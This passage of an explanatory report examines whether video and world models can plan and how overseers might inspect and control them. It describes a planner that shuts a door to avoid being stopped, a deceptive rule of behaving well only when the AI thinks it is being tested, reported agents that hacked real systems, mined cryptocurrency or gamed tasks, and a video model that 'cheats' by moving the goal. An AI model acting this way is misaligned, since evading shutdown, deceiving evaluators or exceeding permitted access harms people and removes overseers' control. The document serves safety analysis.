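In the reported accuracy tests, the method finished the best two candidates instead, which leaves 66. It found a correct route on 98.7% of 4×4 mazes, compared with 86.8% for ordinary sampling with the same budget. On 10×10 mazes the figures were 19.7% and 9.9%. The budget excludes the computation needed to decode each estimate into pictures, roughly one and a half runs. In timed tests with a smaller budget, the method was 3.2 times as fast as ordinary sampling on the smallest mazes and only 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

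The program that scores the estimates has the positions of the elf, the gift and every patch of lake. It rewards a route for ending nearer the gift and penalises time spent on the lake. This outside program compares the routes, which is the part of planning that a single clip doesn't demonstrate. The video model and the program together certainly plan, so a test of the model alone can understate what it can do with a modest amount of extra code.

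### The limit at 12 moves

The search can't help when no candidate contains a full solution. Wan2.2 reliably solved mazes that needed up to nine moves, but its success fell sharply at around 12 moves and was below 10% at 13 or more. The number of hazards made almost no difference. On 8×8 mazes, success had a correlation of −0.81 with route length and close to zero with the share of the grid covered by lake.

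Newman and colleagues suspect that the elf runs out of time because Wan2.2 produces only about five seconds of video. They tested this by chaining clips. They picked a clip in which the elf had made legal progress, used its last frame as the first frame of a new clip, and ran the search again, up to three times in all. On mazes that needed 10 to 13 moves, ordinary sampling succeeded 7.3% of the time, screening alone 16.4%, and screening plus chaining 67.3%. Chaining produced most of the improvement, though it used up to three times the computing power. At 14 moves or more, it raised success only from 2.4% to 14.6%, because mistakes build up from one clip to the next.

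When the route was too long for the clip, Wan2.2 sometimes made the gift slide towards the elf, or drew a second elf next to the gift and had that one touch it. In a few specially built mazes, the gift was only two cells away but a wall of lake forced a detour of eight moves. Moving the gift accounted for 80% of the failures in these mazes. In another set, a single lake tile separated the elf from the gift. The elf took the detour of four or five moves in only 6% of clips, and in most of the failures it walked straight across the lake. Each of these sets contained only a handful of mazes, so the percentages are rough. A robot that followed a clip where the gift moves would reach for something that isn't there, so a plan like this would be useless for causing harm and unsafe for other tasks.

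Better training seems able to raise the limit considerably. In May 2026, *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* described how to train a small version of Wan2.2 with rewards that a program can check, on mazes, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and FlowFree (joining coloured dots without crossing lines). Zhang, Gao and their co-workers went further with ViDecide, which treats each move as a separate decision. Their model makes the video one segment at a time, each depending on the ones before, and produces a special final frame when it has solved the puzzle. If a solution fails, the method goes back to just before the mistake and samples continuations until one works. It then trains the model to turn the noise that produced the bad move into the good one.

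They also concentrated training on high noise levels, where the next move is still hidden and the network has to work it out. In ordinary training the noise level t′ comes from a standard distribution. ViDecide replaces it with

t = s · t′ / (1 + (s − 1) · t′)

where s is greater than 1. With s = 5, for example, a noise level of 0.5 becomes 0.83. This fits the Princeton result, since a route that takes shape while the video is mostly noise is a route the network has to learn at that stage. On robot videos, this change alone raised success from 33.3% to 73.9%.

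Across four sets of puzzles and simulated robot tasks, ViDecide had an average success rate of 83.8%, compared with 23.3% for ordinary training on example solutions. A clip succeeded only if it reached the goal and every move was legal. The models had trained on thousands of puzzles of each kind in the game sets, so this is planning within familiar games, though it carried over to larger puzzles and new layouts. The failure at 12 moves therefore seems to result from how ordinary video models generate and learn, which developers can change.

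### Does the route settle early or late?

A second study from March 2026, *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, seems to conflict with the Princeton study on timing. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) decoded the same kind of estimate from a version of Wan2.2 further trained on reasoning puzzles, and often saw several answers at once. In one maze, an early estimate showed a robot taking both the upper and the lower route, and the upper one later faded away. In another example, a plant moved toward four shelves before the estimates settled on one. The researchers checked 200 examples by hand and found overlapping alternatives in 72% of them. Most of the others were simple tasks in which the model went straight to an answer.

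This looks like a model comparing options, which would be planning in the full sense, but it may be a side effect of training. Training on squared error pushes the network to predict the average of all the clips that fit the noisy input, and the average of two routes is a picture with two faint routes in it. The faint alternatives may therefore show only which outcomes still fit the noisy input. Wang and colleagues reply that ordinary blur has no clear meaning, whereas these alternatives are sensible answers to the task, but an average of sensible answers would also look sensible. Their better evidence is that the specially trained model showed many more alternatives than ordinary video generators did. That isn't conclusive either, because a model that has learned more legal moves has more of them to average.

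Wang and colleagues also tested where in the process the answer is vulnerable. At a single denoising step, they replaced the whole half-finished video with fresh noise and let the model continue. Its score on a set of reasoning puzzles fell from 0.685 to below 0.3, on a scale where people score 0.974. When they instead kept one frame noisy through every step, the score fell much less, because the network could rebuild that frame from its neighbours. They conclude that the reasoning happens over the denoising steps, whereas the Google DeepMind team had suggested that it happens from frame to frame. The experiment supports this only in part, since replacing the whole video at one step is a much more severe disruption than keeping one frame noisy. It does show that the answer is stored in the half-finished video and is hard to recover once lost.

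Noise did the most damage when it was added around steps 20 to 30 of roughly 50. The Princeton team found the route mostly in place by step 5 of 40. These results are compatible because noise can do the most damage after the route has settled. A route that settles at step 5 can still be destroyed at step 25, when few steps remain to make a new one. The Princeton similarity score can also reach 93% while a faint second route is still visible, as in the four-cell example. The two teams also used different models and tasks, and extra training on puzzles may well make a model settle on a route later.

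Researchers still disagree about whether the later steps can correct a bad plan. Wang and colleagues show a bouncing ball whose path narrows from four possible end points to the right one, and a set of cubes that starts with the wrong number and ends with the right one. But the Princeton reruns mostly kept their routes, and He and colleagues likewise found that later steps mainly refined early guesses and seldom fixed errors. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (September 2026) found that when a video model marked out objects in pictures, the outlines after 20 steps were nearly identical to those after all 49, though marking out an object is simpler than finding a route.

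Ordinary video models seem to settle on a plan early and rarely change it, while specially trained models may sometimes correct themselves. Running the Princeton measurement on the specially trained Wan2.2, with the same mazes, would answer most of the remaining questions. Until then, an overseer who wants to catch a bad plan should check at several points up to about the halfway mark, because checking only at step 5 could miss a later change.

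### Twelve moves and 27 hours

Language models are far ahead on long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, largely software work. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. By comparison, a person could trace a 12-move route through one of the Princeton mazes in seconds.

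Dividing one number by the other would be a mistake, because the test conditions differ. METR gives its models tools, so they can run a program, read the error and try again for hours, while a video model that makes one five-second clip gets no feedback. Chaining is a crude form of feedback, and adding it to screening raised success on long mazes from 16% to 67%, so some of the gap comes from the set-up rather than the network. The Princeton study also used downloadable models that were already behind the best commercial ones, and software tasks suit a model that works in text. A 27-hour horizon is weak evidence of physical skill, since a language model could spend a day repairing a database and still be unable to predict how a cup will tip.

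A cyberattack or an attempt to escape human control would take many steps, each depending on the last. Language-model agents can now string together a day's worth of such steps, and no result for a video model on its own comes close. Even on mazes, video models have little advantage. Gemini 3 Pro, working in text, beat Veo 3 at them, and a language model that can run code could write a short search program that solves every maze of this kind. The Princeton team used such a program to get the correct answers. Anyone worried about a video product that plans over hours or days should first look at the language model inside it.

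Video planning might matter more for the next few seconds of physical movement. ViDecide solved 78.0% of a set of simulated tasks in which a two-armed robot had to rearrange blocks, compared with 63.9% for the strongest earlier method. For now these are toy tasks, but problems of this kind are awkward for language models.

A maze route is not evidence of a goal, either. The prompt told the model to make the elf reach the gift, and a different prompt would have sent the elf somewhere else. The gift may slide because the prompt asked for a clip that ends with the elf touching it, and a clip with a moving gift fits most of that description. This is a simpler explanation than an agent so set on winning that it cheats, though the Princeton team does describe the behaviour as cheating. Evidence of a goal would be the model pursuing the same outcome when the prompt didn't mention it, or finding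 another way after someone blocked the first. None of the maze studies tested for this. Whether a model can plan towards an objective that a designer has written down is a separate question.

### What an overseer can see

Suppose a robot arm in a chemical plant is about to open the wrong valve. The chance that someone notices in time depends on the kind of system that drives the arm.

If a language model is in charge, it may first write out which valve it has chosen, why, and what it expects to happen. A person can read this, and a program can search thousands of such records for the word "valve". The record may also include alternatives the model rejected and its reasons, which no picture shows. But written reasoning can leave out or misdescribe what led the model to its answer.

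If a video model makes a clip of the movement and the arm copies it, an overseer could check the unfinished clip and stop a bad movement early. Newman and colleagues needed 1.2 minutes to bring a clip to step 5, decode it and score it, compared with 8.1 minutes to finish it. Unlike written reasoning, this early version comes from the same numbers that will become the finished clip, so it can't easily show one movement while the system produces another, at least if the Princeton results hold more widely. But it shows only what the arm will do, not why. A clip of a hand opening a valve looks the same whether the system has misread a label or someone has told it to cause a leak.

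This window is also less useful than it sounds. In most products the finished clip is available soon afterward, so an early look mainly saves time unless the machine acts before the clip is complete. Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's intermediate steps, and some models now take very few steps. Wang and colleagues tested a four-step version of Wan2.2 and found that, in some tasks, the noise fell so fast in the first step that the alternatives were hard to see.

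Models that generate video piece by piece show an overseer even less of the plan in advance. In a standard model, an early estimate shows the whole route. A streaming model finishes one piece before it starts the next, so an early estimate covers only the next piece. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that each finished piece is also hard to revise. ViDecide works piece by piece too, so the change that made video models much better at planning also hides the later part of the plan until the model reaches it. The overseer can still stop the system after every move. That is enough for a block puzzle, but less useful if the first few moves look harmless and only the last one does damage.

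A latent world model gives an overseer the least to inspect. The overseer can see the goal image, the chosen movement and the score of each candidate, but the predicted outcomes, including those of the rejected movements, are lists of numbers. Engineers can train a second network to turn the numbers into images, but that network will fill in whatever the numbers leave out. If the decoded image shows an empty room, the model may have predicted that the worker will have left, or it may never have kept track of the worker.

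Researchers can still experiment on a video model's internal numbers, as they do with language models. Wang and colleagues ran their model on two scenes with different objects and swapped the internal numbers between them, one layer at a time. Swapping a single middle layer could make the model pick out the wrong object. This shows roughly where in the network the choice forms, but the test was specially designed, and nobody could repeat it for every movement of a working robot.

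One hopeful argument about world models is that they could make AI systems easier to inspect. A language model mixes its knowledge, its predictions and whatever drives its choices in one set of weights, so it is hard to examine any of them alone. A system with an explicit world model would keep its model of the world separate from the part that chooses actions. Before a robot arm moved, a program could read the predicted result ("valve B open, pressure rising, one person in the room") and block the action if it led to a forbidden state. Engineers could also test the predictions against reality without having to trust the part that chooses.

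Separating prediction from choice helps only if someone can read the prediction. The case for separating them is strong with what Fei-Fei Li calls a simulator, which has an explicit list of objects and their positions. But many systems called world models don't work that way. Video models have no such list, and latent models predict unlabeled numbers, so a latent model can separate prediction from choice and still be unreadable. Developers may also prefer unreadable models if they work better, and recent world-action models, which seem to plan without an explicit simulator, suggest that they might.

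Even a readable simulator covers only what its engineers put in it. If it tracked the pressure in every pipe in the plant but not whether the alarm was on, a plan that began by disabling the alarm would pass every check. Written reasoning isn't limited to a fixed list of variables, so a language model might mention the alarm even if nobody thought to ask about it. The simulator is probably still easier to oversee for a narrow physical job with known hazards, such as keeping a robot arm away from people, but that advantage mostly disappears in open-ended work, where nobody can list the dangers in advance.

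## Check whether anything gives the system a goal

An interactive world model can predict whether a robot gripper's movement will leave a cup standing, tip it over or smash it. Its training rewards correct predictions and favours none of these outcomes. To bring about one outcome rather than another, a system also needs a way to rank outcomes and a way to choose actions based on that ranking.

A predictor becomes an agent when developers combine three parts. The world model predicts where each action would lead. A cost function scores each predicted result, with lower scores for better ones. (Many designers use a reward instead, which is a cost with the sign flipped.) The last part chooses the actions, either by planning, which means searching through candidate action sequences, or with a learned policy, which learned in training what kind of action scores well and may not compare options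 when it acts.

Yann LeCun, a New York University computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has argued for years that machines need this combination. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes the version with search, in which someone specifies a target state and an optimisation procedure finds actions that would lead there.

Product descriptions don't always mention these parts, so it helps to know what engineers call them. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) lists six layers in a typical safety-critical system, including a "reward head", which predicts the reward from the latent state, and a "rollout engine", which runs the world model several steps ahead. If the documentation mentions a reward head, that is good evidence that somebody has given the system a goal.

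### How a planner chooses, and how it breaks a vase

The usual search method, model predictive control, is the loop that moved the cup: propose action sequences, predict where each leads, score them, carry out the first action of the best one, and replan from a new image. In symbols, the encoded image is a state s₀, and the world model f predicts each later state in turn: s₁ = f(s₀, a₁), then s₂ = f(s₁, a₂), and so on to s_H. The cup planner scored only how close the end state came to a goal image. A more general planner adds up a cost c for every step, so the total cost of a sequence is

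J(a₁, …, a_H) = c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_H, a_H)

and the planner looks for the sequence that makes J smallest. H is the planning horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. Carrying out one action at a time limits the damage from bad predictions, because each new plan starts from what the camera actually shows.

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a door with a parcel for a desk four metres away, with a vase in between. The designers give the robot 1 penalty point for every metre it drives and 10 for every metre left between the parcel and the desk at the end. The world model predicts the outcomes of three plans as follows.

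| Plan | Predicted result | Driving | Distance left | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive straight | Parcel at the desk, vase broken | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Go round | Parcel at the desk, vase intact | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Stay at the door | Parcel at the door, vase intact | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The robot drives through the vase even though its world model correctly predicted that the vase would break. A better world model would lead to the same choice, because the designers gave the robot no penalty for breaking vases.

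A penalty of 100 points for a broken vase raises the straight route to 104, so the robot goes round. But suppose the vase stands slightly to one side, and the model gives the straight route only a 2% chance of hitting it. The expected penalty is then 2 points, the route costs 6 in total, and the robot takes it. A designer who can't accept that can set a hard limit, or guardrail, instead. The planner then considers only plans that satisfy

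g(s_k) ≤ 0 at every step k

where g might be the predicted chance of breaking something, minus 0.01. The straight route now fails, however cheap it is.

The same arithmetic can lead a planner to act against the people around it. Suppose the vase is back in the middle, with its 100-point penalty, and the model predicts that the owner will come in and press the stop button when the robot has driven five metres of the detour, leaving the parcel two metres from the desk. The total penalty for that plan is 5 + 20 = 25. If the robot first pushes the door shut so that the owner can't get in, it drives three more metres but the total falls to 10, so the planner chooses to shut the door. Nobody programmed it to avoid being stopped. It does so because stopping early would leave the parcel further from the desk.

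The planner can find this plan only if the model represents the owner and the button, the planning horizon extends to when the button matters, and the robot can move the door. A warehouse arm that plans the positions of boxes two seconds ahead meets none of these conditions. A household robot that plans an afternoon's work might meet all of them, so an assessor should check each one.

### Goals that someone wrote down and goals that training left behind

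LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes explicit from implicit agency in *Goals Without Authors*. Explicit agency comes from the systems engineers build around a model, such as a loop that keeps prompting it until the task is done. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that the model picked up in training without anyone specifying it. The robot's cost function is explicit, and anyone with access to the code can read it. A policy that learned from the same cost function might have picked up a slightly different goal, such as "head for desks".

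| System | What supplies the goal | Can anyone read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video generator alone | The prompt, for one clip | Yes |
| Interactive world model | The person or program that steers it | Usually |
| World model with a search | The cost function | Yes if people wrote it, only partly if a network learned it |
| Policy that learned by reward | Whatever the reward taught it | No, only its behaviour |
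| Language-model agent | The prompt, plus whatever training left behind | The prompt yes, the rest only in part |

### LeCun's case for explicit objectives

LeCun thinks a readable goal makes planners much safer than language models. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an agent with a world model and an "intrinsic cost" module, which rates the agent's discomfort as a single number. Running low on power or handling a dangerous tool would raise the number, and seeing joy in nearby people would lower it. Engineers would hard-wire this module so that learning couldn't change it. A separate module, the critic, would learn to estimate future costs. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) called such systems "objective-driven AI" and described reasoning and planning as minimising an energy, which plays the role of the cost.

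LeCun argues that developers have limited control over language models because they fine-tune them on answers from experts, and the number of possible questions is infinite. Training therefore always misses what he calls a long tail of prompts. A planner, by contrast, checks its objectives and guardrails each time it chooses an action, including in situations that no one foresaw. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said such systems would be "controllable and safe by design". According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he has also compared making AI safe to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation.

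LeCun has a commercial interest in the argument because he chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised more than $1 billion to build world models. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

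A guardrail such as the 1% limit on breakages applies even in rooms where the robot never trained, and fine-tuning gives no such assurance. But the limit covers only predicted breakages. If the world model wasn't trained on glass sculptures and predicts that one will behave like a rock, a plan that breaks the sculpture can pass the check. "Safe by design" therefore depends on accurate predictions and on whether the designers listed the right things to limit.

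LeCun's description of current agents is also out of date, because they routinely write down what they expect a command to do before they run it. He concedes in the interview that generating many candidate answers and picking the best is a primitive kind of search. His better point is that a language model doesn't separate its predictions from its choices, so nobody can place a guardrail between them.

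### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give brain-like AI safe motivations, shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what advanced AI will look like. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that the safety case depends entirely on the intrinsic cost, and that nobody knows what to put in it.

Byrnes starts with hunger, pain and curiosity, three drives that LeCun suggests. A robot that avoids hunger, meaning a low battery, and can foresee its owners declining to recharge it has a reason to persuade them otherwise or to arrange a power supply they don't control. Staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing interference help with almost any goal, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. Byrnes says removing the three drives doesn't solve the problem, because a goal like designing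 a better solar cell creates the same incentives, and an AI that learns for itself probably needs curiosity anyway.

LeCun's own account of curiosity somewhat supports this worry. He told Manyika that a system that can't predict the result of an action should take the action and see what happens, as infants in high chairs throw toys on the floor to watch them fall. By that reasoning, if the delivery robot couldn't predict what would happen when it hit the vase, it would have a reason to hit it once.

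LeCun has also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. That's probably true, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's argument, because the planner shut the door without any such drive. It needed only the goal of delivering a parcel and a model good enough to predict what the owner would do.

The paper's remedy is to add kinder drives, such as finding people's pain unpleasant. It describes these in only a few phrases, so Byrnes fills in a plausible version. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful, whether one is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it, and install it in the cost module. Byrnes then imagines an AI that would get the best rating on every question by strapping people into beds and giving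 them endless heroin, so that they thank it over and over.

Byrnes doesn't claim that an AI would necessarily do this, but he points out that the design relies on two networks to judge situations unlike any they trained on. The frozen network has to score scenes that no rater ever saw, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans that no one has ever tried. A planner is more likely than ordinary software to encounter unfamiliar inputs, because it tries out options until it finds one with an unusually low cost. If the frozen network mistakes a strange texture for a happy crowd, for example, the search is likely to find that error. LeCun wanted the network hard-wired to protect against drift, but this also prevents the system from learning to correct the error.

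Some of the hard-wiring is also adjustable. In the 2022 paper, another module, the configurator, can adjust the intrinsic cost so that the agent behaves differently at different times. Whoever or whatever controls the configurator has some control over the goal.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's H-JEPA architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections, including a module called the Altruism Controller. For unfamiliar situations, it recommends that people and AI systems keep working on science and keep bringing their models of the world into agreement, instead of relying on a value function that engineers fixed at the start. It concedes that the modified design isn't provably safe, but says the same of rival approaches, including training language models on human feedback. The comparison is fair, but the concession gives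 up LeCun's stronger claim that his systems would be safe by construction.

Byrnes's objection matters more for more general systems. For a robot arm behind a fence, engineers can list the hazards, measure them and set limits that hold, so LeCun's case is strong. But his 2022 paper is about building autonomous machine intelligence that learns about the whole world, and nobody can list all the hazards of that. Byrnes compares this to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that has only a few vague sentences on whether the species will care about people. He thinks such a programme should stop until its researchers have an answer.

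### Parmar's argument about agents that can simulate

Manoj Parmar, of SovereignAI Security Labs, argues that a good world model makes an agent more prone to misbehave. Part of the argument concerns reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. An agent with a world model can simulate thousands of shortcuts before taking one. In one of Parmar's scenarios, a robot keeps repeating a motion that its reward head rates highly but that doesn't complete the task. Its supervisors may not notice because the simulated futures look coherent.

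Another part concerns deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing because it is being tested, and pursues something else later. An agent that can simulate its evaluators could estimate how likely it is that the present situation is a test. Parmar writes the resulting rule roughly like this:

if P(this is a test) > τ, act as the evaluators want; otherwise pursue G

Here τ is a threshold and G is a goal that conflicts with the evaluators' wishes. The rule shows how deception would work if the agent already had G. A simulator could help an agent hide a bad goal, but it doesn't explain where the goal came from.

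The reward-hacking argument has more evidence behind it. Parmar cites experiments in which agents trained by reward learned a stand-in goal that worked in training but failed when conditions changed. Designers also already know that policies can exploit a simulator's errors. It's reasonable to expect that an agent with a simulator would find such shortcuts sooner, though how much sooner is still a matter of reasoning rather than measurement.

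Parmar's own experiments test whether a small disturbance to one input carries over into a world model's later predictions, not whether the model has goals. The disturbance grew and then faded in a toy network, and its effect was far weaker in a small test copy of a real world model. Parmar calls the deception argument "not a hypothetical", but the study he cites for that is about deception in writing legislation, a language task. He acknowledges elsewhere that nobody has directly demonstrated deceptive alignment or misdirected goals in frontier world models.

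The deception argument also requires a world model that represents evaluators, tests and the consequences of failing them. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI companies, safety tests and retraining, while a model trained on robot footage learns about objects like cups and tables. Parmar makes the argument about world models, but it applies better to language models, and the recent evidence supports this.

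### What language-model agents have done

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed three cases in which a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth. In each test the model had to find a secret piece of text, the "flag", on a fictional target machine. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available, and none of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

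In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation in its written reasoning, and in July Anthropic largely took this reasoning at face value. Anthropic then reran the model from midway points in the transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real. Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the fault as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

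Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. The models had the goal of getting the flag in the same sense that the robot had the goal of getting the parcel to the desk, and they gave too little weight to damage to strangers' computers. Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company, went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack wasn't authorised, which resembles adding the vase to the cost function. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

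Other cases look less like tunnel vision. LawZero describes an agent at Alibaba that, during normal operation rather than an experiment, opened a connection out of the company's network and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. In 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put leading models into simulated high-stakes jobs, and some of the models secretly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These scenarios were artificial, and LawZero acknowledges that such studies often can't establish what causes the behaviour.

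GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, shows something closer to what Parmar describes. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, report that the model occasionally reasons about how its present actions might shape future versions of itself. For example, it sometimes reasons that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. The researchers hadn't tried to provoke this, and the test environments didn't mention training.

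In these examples the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, so this isn't deceptive alignment. It does show one ability that deceptive alignment requires, because a model has to think about training before it can behave well on purpose to avoid being changed. Højmark and Newman suspect the habit came from reinforcement learning, as the model learned to reason about what its graders reward. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a simpler fault, in which GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach correct answers after the security firm Irregular told it not to.

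### Is it the technology, or where people have looked?

Nothing comparable has come to light about video generators or world models, partly because few people have looked. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists 16 rounds of work on new models between August 2024 and July 2026, all on language models. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers relevant to the safety of robots and other physical AI, and says that earlier safety surveys largely cover purely digital systems. Most of the threats it catalogues are things outsiders do to a robot, such as fooling its cameras, and few concern what a robot might do to raise its own score.

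The methods also work better on language models. Højmark and Newman found GLM-5.3's reasoning about training by reading transcripts, and Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts. A planner that works in latent states doesn't write transcripts, so if it had learned to behave differently during tests, researchers would have to infer this from its movements.

Older evidence suggests that reward hacking comes from optimising a score and has little to do with language. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using points as the reward. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* recounts that the boat never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, and outscored human players. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in 2026 that reward hacking is an inevitable result of optimising hard for an imperfect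 objective. Planners and robot policies also optimise imperfect objectives, so they are probably susceptible too.

However, the recent cases do seem to be more severe because of the technology. The worst the boat could do was lose a race. Claude Mythos 5 had an internet connection, the skill to attack real systems and many hours to work, and GLM-5.3 knew enough about AI training to reason about its own. No world model on its own has all of these. Robots and planners probably cheat on their scores more often than the published record suggests, but so far they have had much less power to do harm.

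Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by putting a simulated robot in a room with a person and a stop button, giving it an ordinary task, and lengthening its planning horizon step by step. They would count how often the chosen plan kept the person away from the button. A planner with an explicit cost function scores every candidate plan, so they could also see a plan that keeps the person away, such as shutting the door, rise in the ranking before the robot chose it.

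### A video of a schemer

A film studio could ask a video generator for a scene in which a robot smiles at its engineers by day and copies itself onto a memory stick at night. It isn't obvious that the generator is scheming when it depicts a character that schemes.

Alignment researchers have discussed the same question about language models. On one view, a model that has only learned to predict text is a simulator. It continues a story about a liar with lies and a chemistry lesson with chemistry. It produces likely text without sharing the goal that the liar has in the story. Its skill at writing scheming characters shows that it has a good model of schemers, which a novelist also needs.

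This view fits video generators better than it fits today's chatbots. Training to remove noise rewards a network for matching real footage and doesn't take into account what happens after someone watches the clip. Each clip normally starts from fresh noise, so a character's plan doesn't carry over to the next clip unless someone supplies earlier footage. If the studio changes the prompt to ask for an honest robot, the scheming should disappear.

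Once a language model has tools, the actions of a character it plays can have real effects. If the character deletes a company's backups and its commands go to a real computer, the backups are gone. LawZero argues that the role can also become a habit, because predicting the writing of people who have goals teaches a model to imitate goal-directed behaviour, which reinforcement learning then strengthens. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that descriptions of AI in the training text affect how often models choose a misaligned action, even before any further training.

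A video generator can safely depict a villain as long as people only watch the clip, because the actions it shows don't happen. That changes if a robot copies the movements in the clip, or if the system is a world-action model, because a real robot then carries them out. Many films show robots turning on their makers, and it's at least conceivable that a network trained on them would sometimes predict that its own robot does the same. Researchers could test this by training two small world-action models, one with such footage and one without, and comparing their behaviour in ambiguous situations.

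Further training with rewards also weakens the argument that these models only simulate. Video models rewarded for solving mazes, where the answer can be checked, learn to earn a high score as well as to imitate footage. Each score covers only one short clip, though, which leaves little room for long-term schemes. Rewarding a model for how long people keep watching would be more worrying, because its score would then depend on what viewers do.

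Merged products need separate assessment. Gemini Omni is partly a language model, so its training data may have included text about AI training and safety tests, as GLM-5.3's evidently did. An assessor can run the standard scheming tests on it in text, along with the biology questions.

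## Trace how predictions become physical actions

A robot accepts only motor commands, such as "move the gripper four centimetres to the left, then close it", so a generated video of an arm lifting a cup must be turned into commands before a robot can act on it. Engineers get commands from predictions in three main ways. They generate a video of the task and copy the movements in it, they search for an action whose predicted result looks right, or they train one network to predict the video and the commands together. The choice affects how fast the robot acts and where a person could stop it.

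### Copying the movements in a generated video

*Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the first approach, a system called UniPi. A user types an instruction, and a video generator produces a clip that starts from the robot's current camera image and shows the robot doing the task. An inverse dynamics model then infers which movement would turn each frame into the next, and the robot makes those movements. The two networks train separately, so the generator can learn from footage that has no record of motor commands.

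In simulation, UniPi learned from 200,000 videos of a robot painting and arranging blocks. Given new instructions, it completed 60.1% of tasks that put a block in a given place and 46.1% of those that put one block beside another. The best rival methods completed 13.2% and 9.6%. The paper also reports 77.1% success on real-robot footage, but this is the share of generated clips whose last frame a classifier labeled as showing a finished task, and no robot carried out the plans. A highly realistic clip could take a minute to generate. In the experiments, the robot followed the whole plan without checking the scene again, so it couldn't react if a block slipped.

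A successor called VERA, which *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes, looks again after each short burst of movement. Its planner is a version of Alibaba's Wan video model that saw 39,816 recordings of real robot arms, pictures only. The inverse dynamics model has more structure than UniPi's. For every pixel p in the camera image, it predicts a small matrix J(p), which gives the distance the pixel will move for a small change δa in the motor commands:

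movement of pixel p = J(p) · δa

To act, VERA measures how far each pixel moves between two generated frames, v(p), and finds the command that fits all the pixels best. It minimises

Σ |J(p) · δa − v(p)|² + λ · |δa|²

summed over the pixels, where λ is a small penalty on large commands. Take an arm with one joint and ignore the penalty. One degree of rotation moves a wrist pixel by 2 pixels and a fingertip pixel by 4. If the clip shows them moving 6 and 12, the answer is 3 degrees. If the generator draws the fingertip slightly wrong, moving 10 instead of 12, the answer is (2 × 6 + 4 × 10) / (4 + 16) = 2.6 degrees. An error in the drawing becomes an error in the world.

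On simple requests to a real robot arm, such as picking up a named object, VERA succeeded 60% of the time. NVIDIA's DreamZero, which predicts video and commands together, succeeded 90% of the time, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded 30% of the time. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, which is a language model that also takes images and has been extended to output motor commands. When VERA failed, its generated video usually showed the task done correctly, and the error came in translating the video into movement. VERA did better than the other two on requests that took some reasoning, such as pushing the button that matches the colour of a wrench, because the others often went for the wrong object.

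A video model's prediction already contains much of the plan, but a robot still needs a translator to turn the predicted video into movements. Engineers can train the translator on recordings of a robot moving at random, and they don't have to retrain it when they switch to a stronger video model. A better video generator could therefore improve robots that people already own.

That generator need not be a robotics product. *Entangle* (2026) showed a robot a clip from Seedance, ByteDance's commercial video model, in which one hand pushes a pen holder forward and the other gathers three pens. The robot did both steps, although nobody had recorded a human demonstration. This was a single example, so it is little evidence of reliability. In *StableIDM* (2026), an inverse dynamics model turned generated clips into successful grasps on a real robot 53.8% of the time, against 42.3% for the best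 alternative. Objects in the clips sometimes passed through each other, which lowered every method's success rate.

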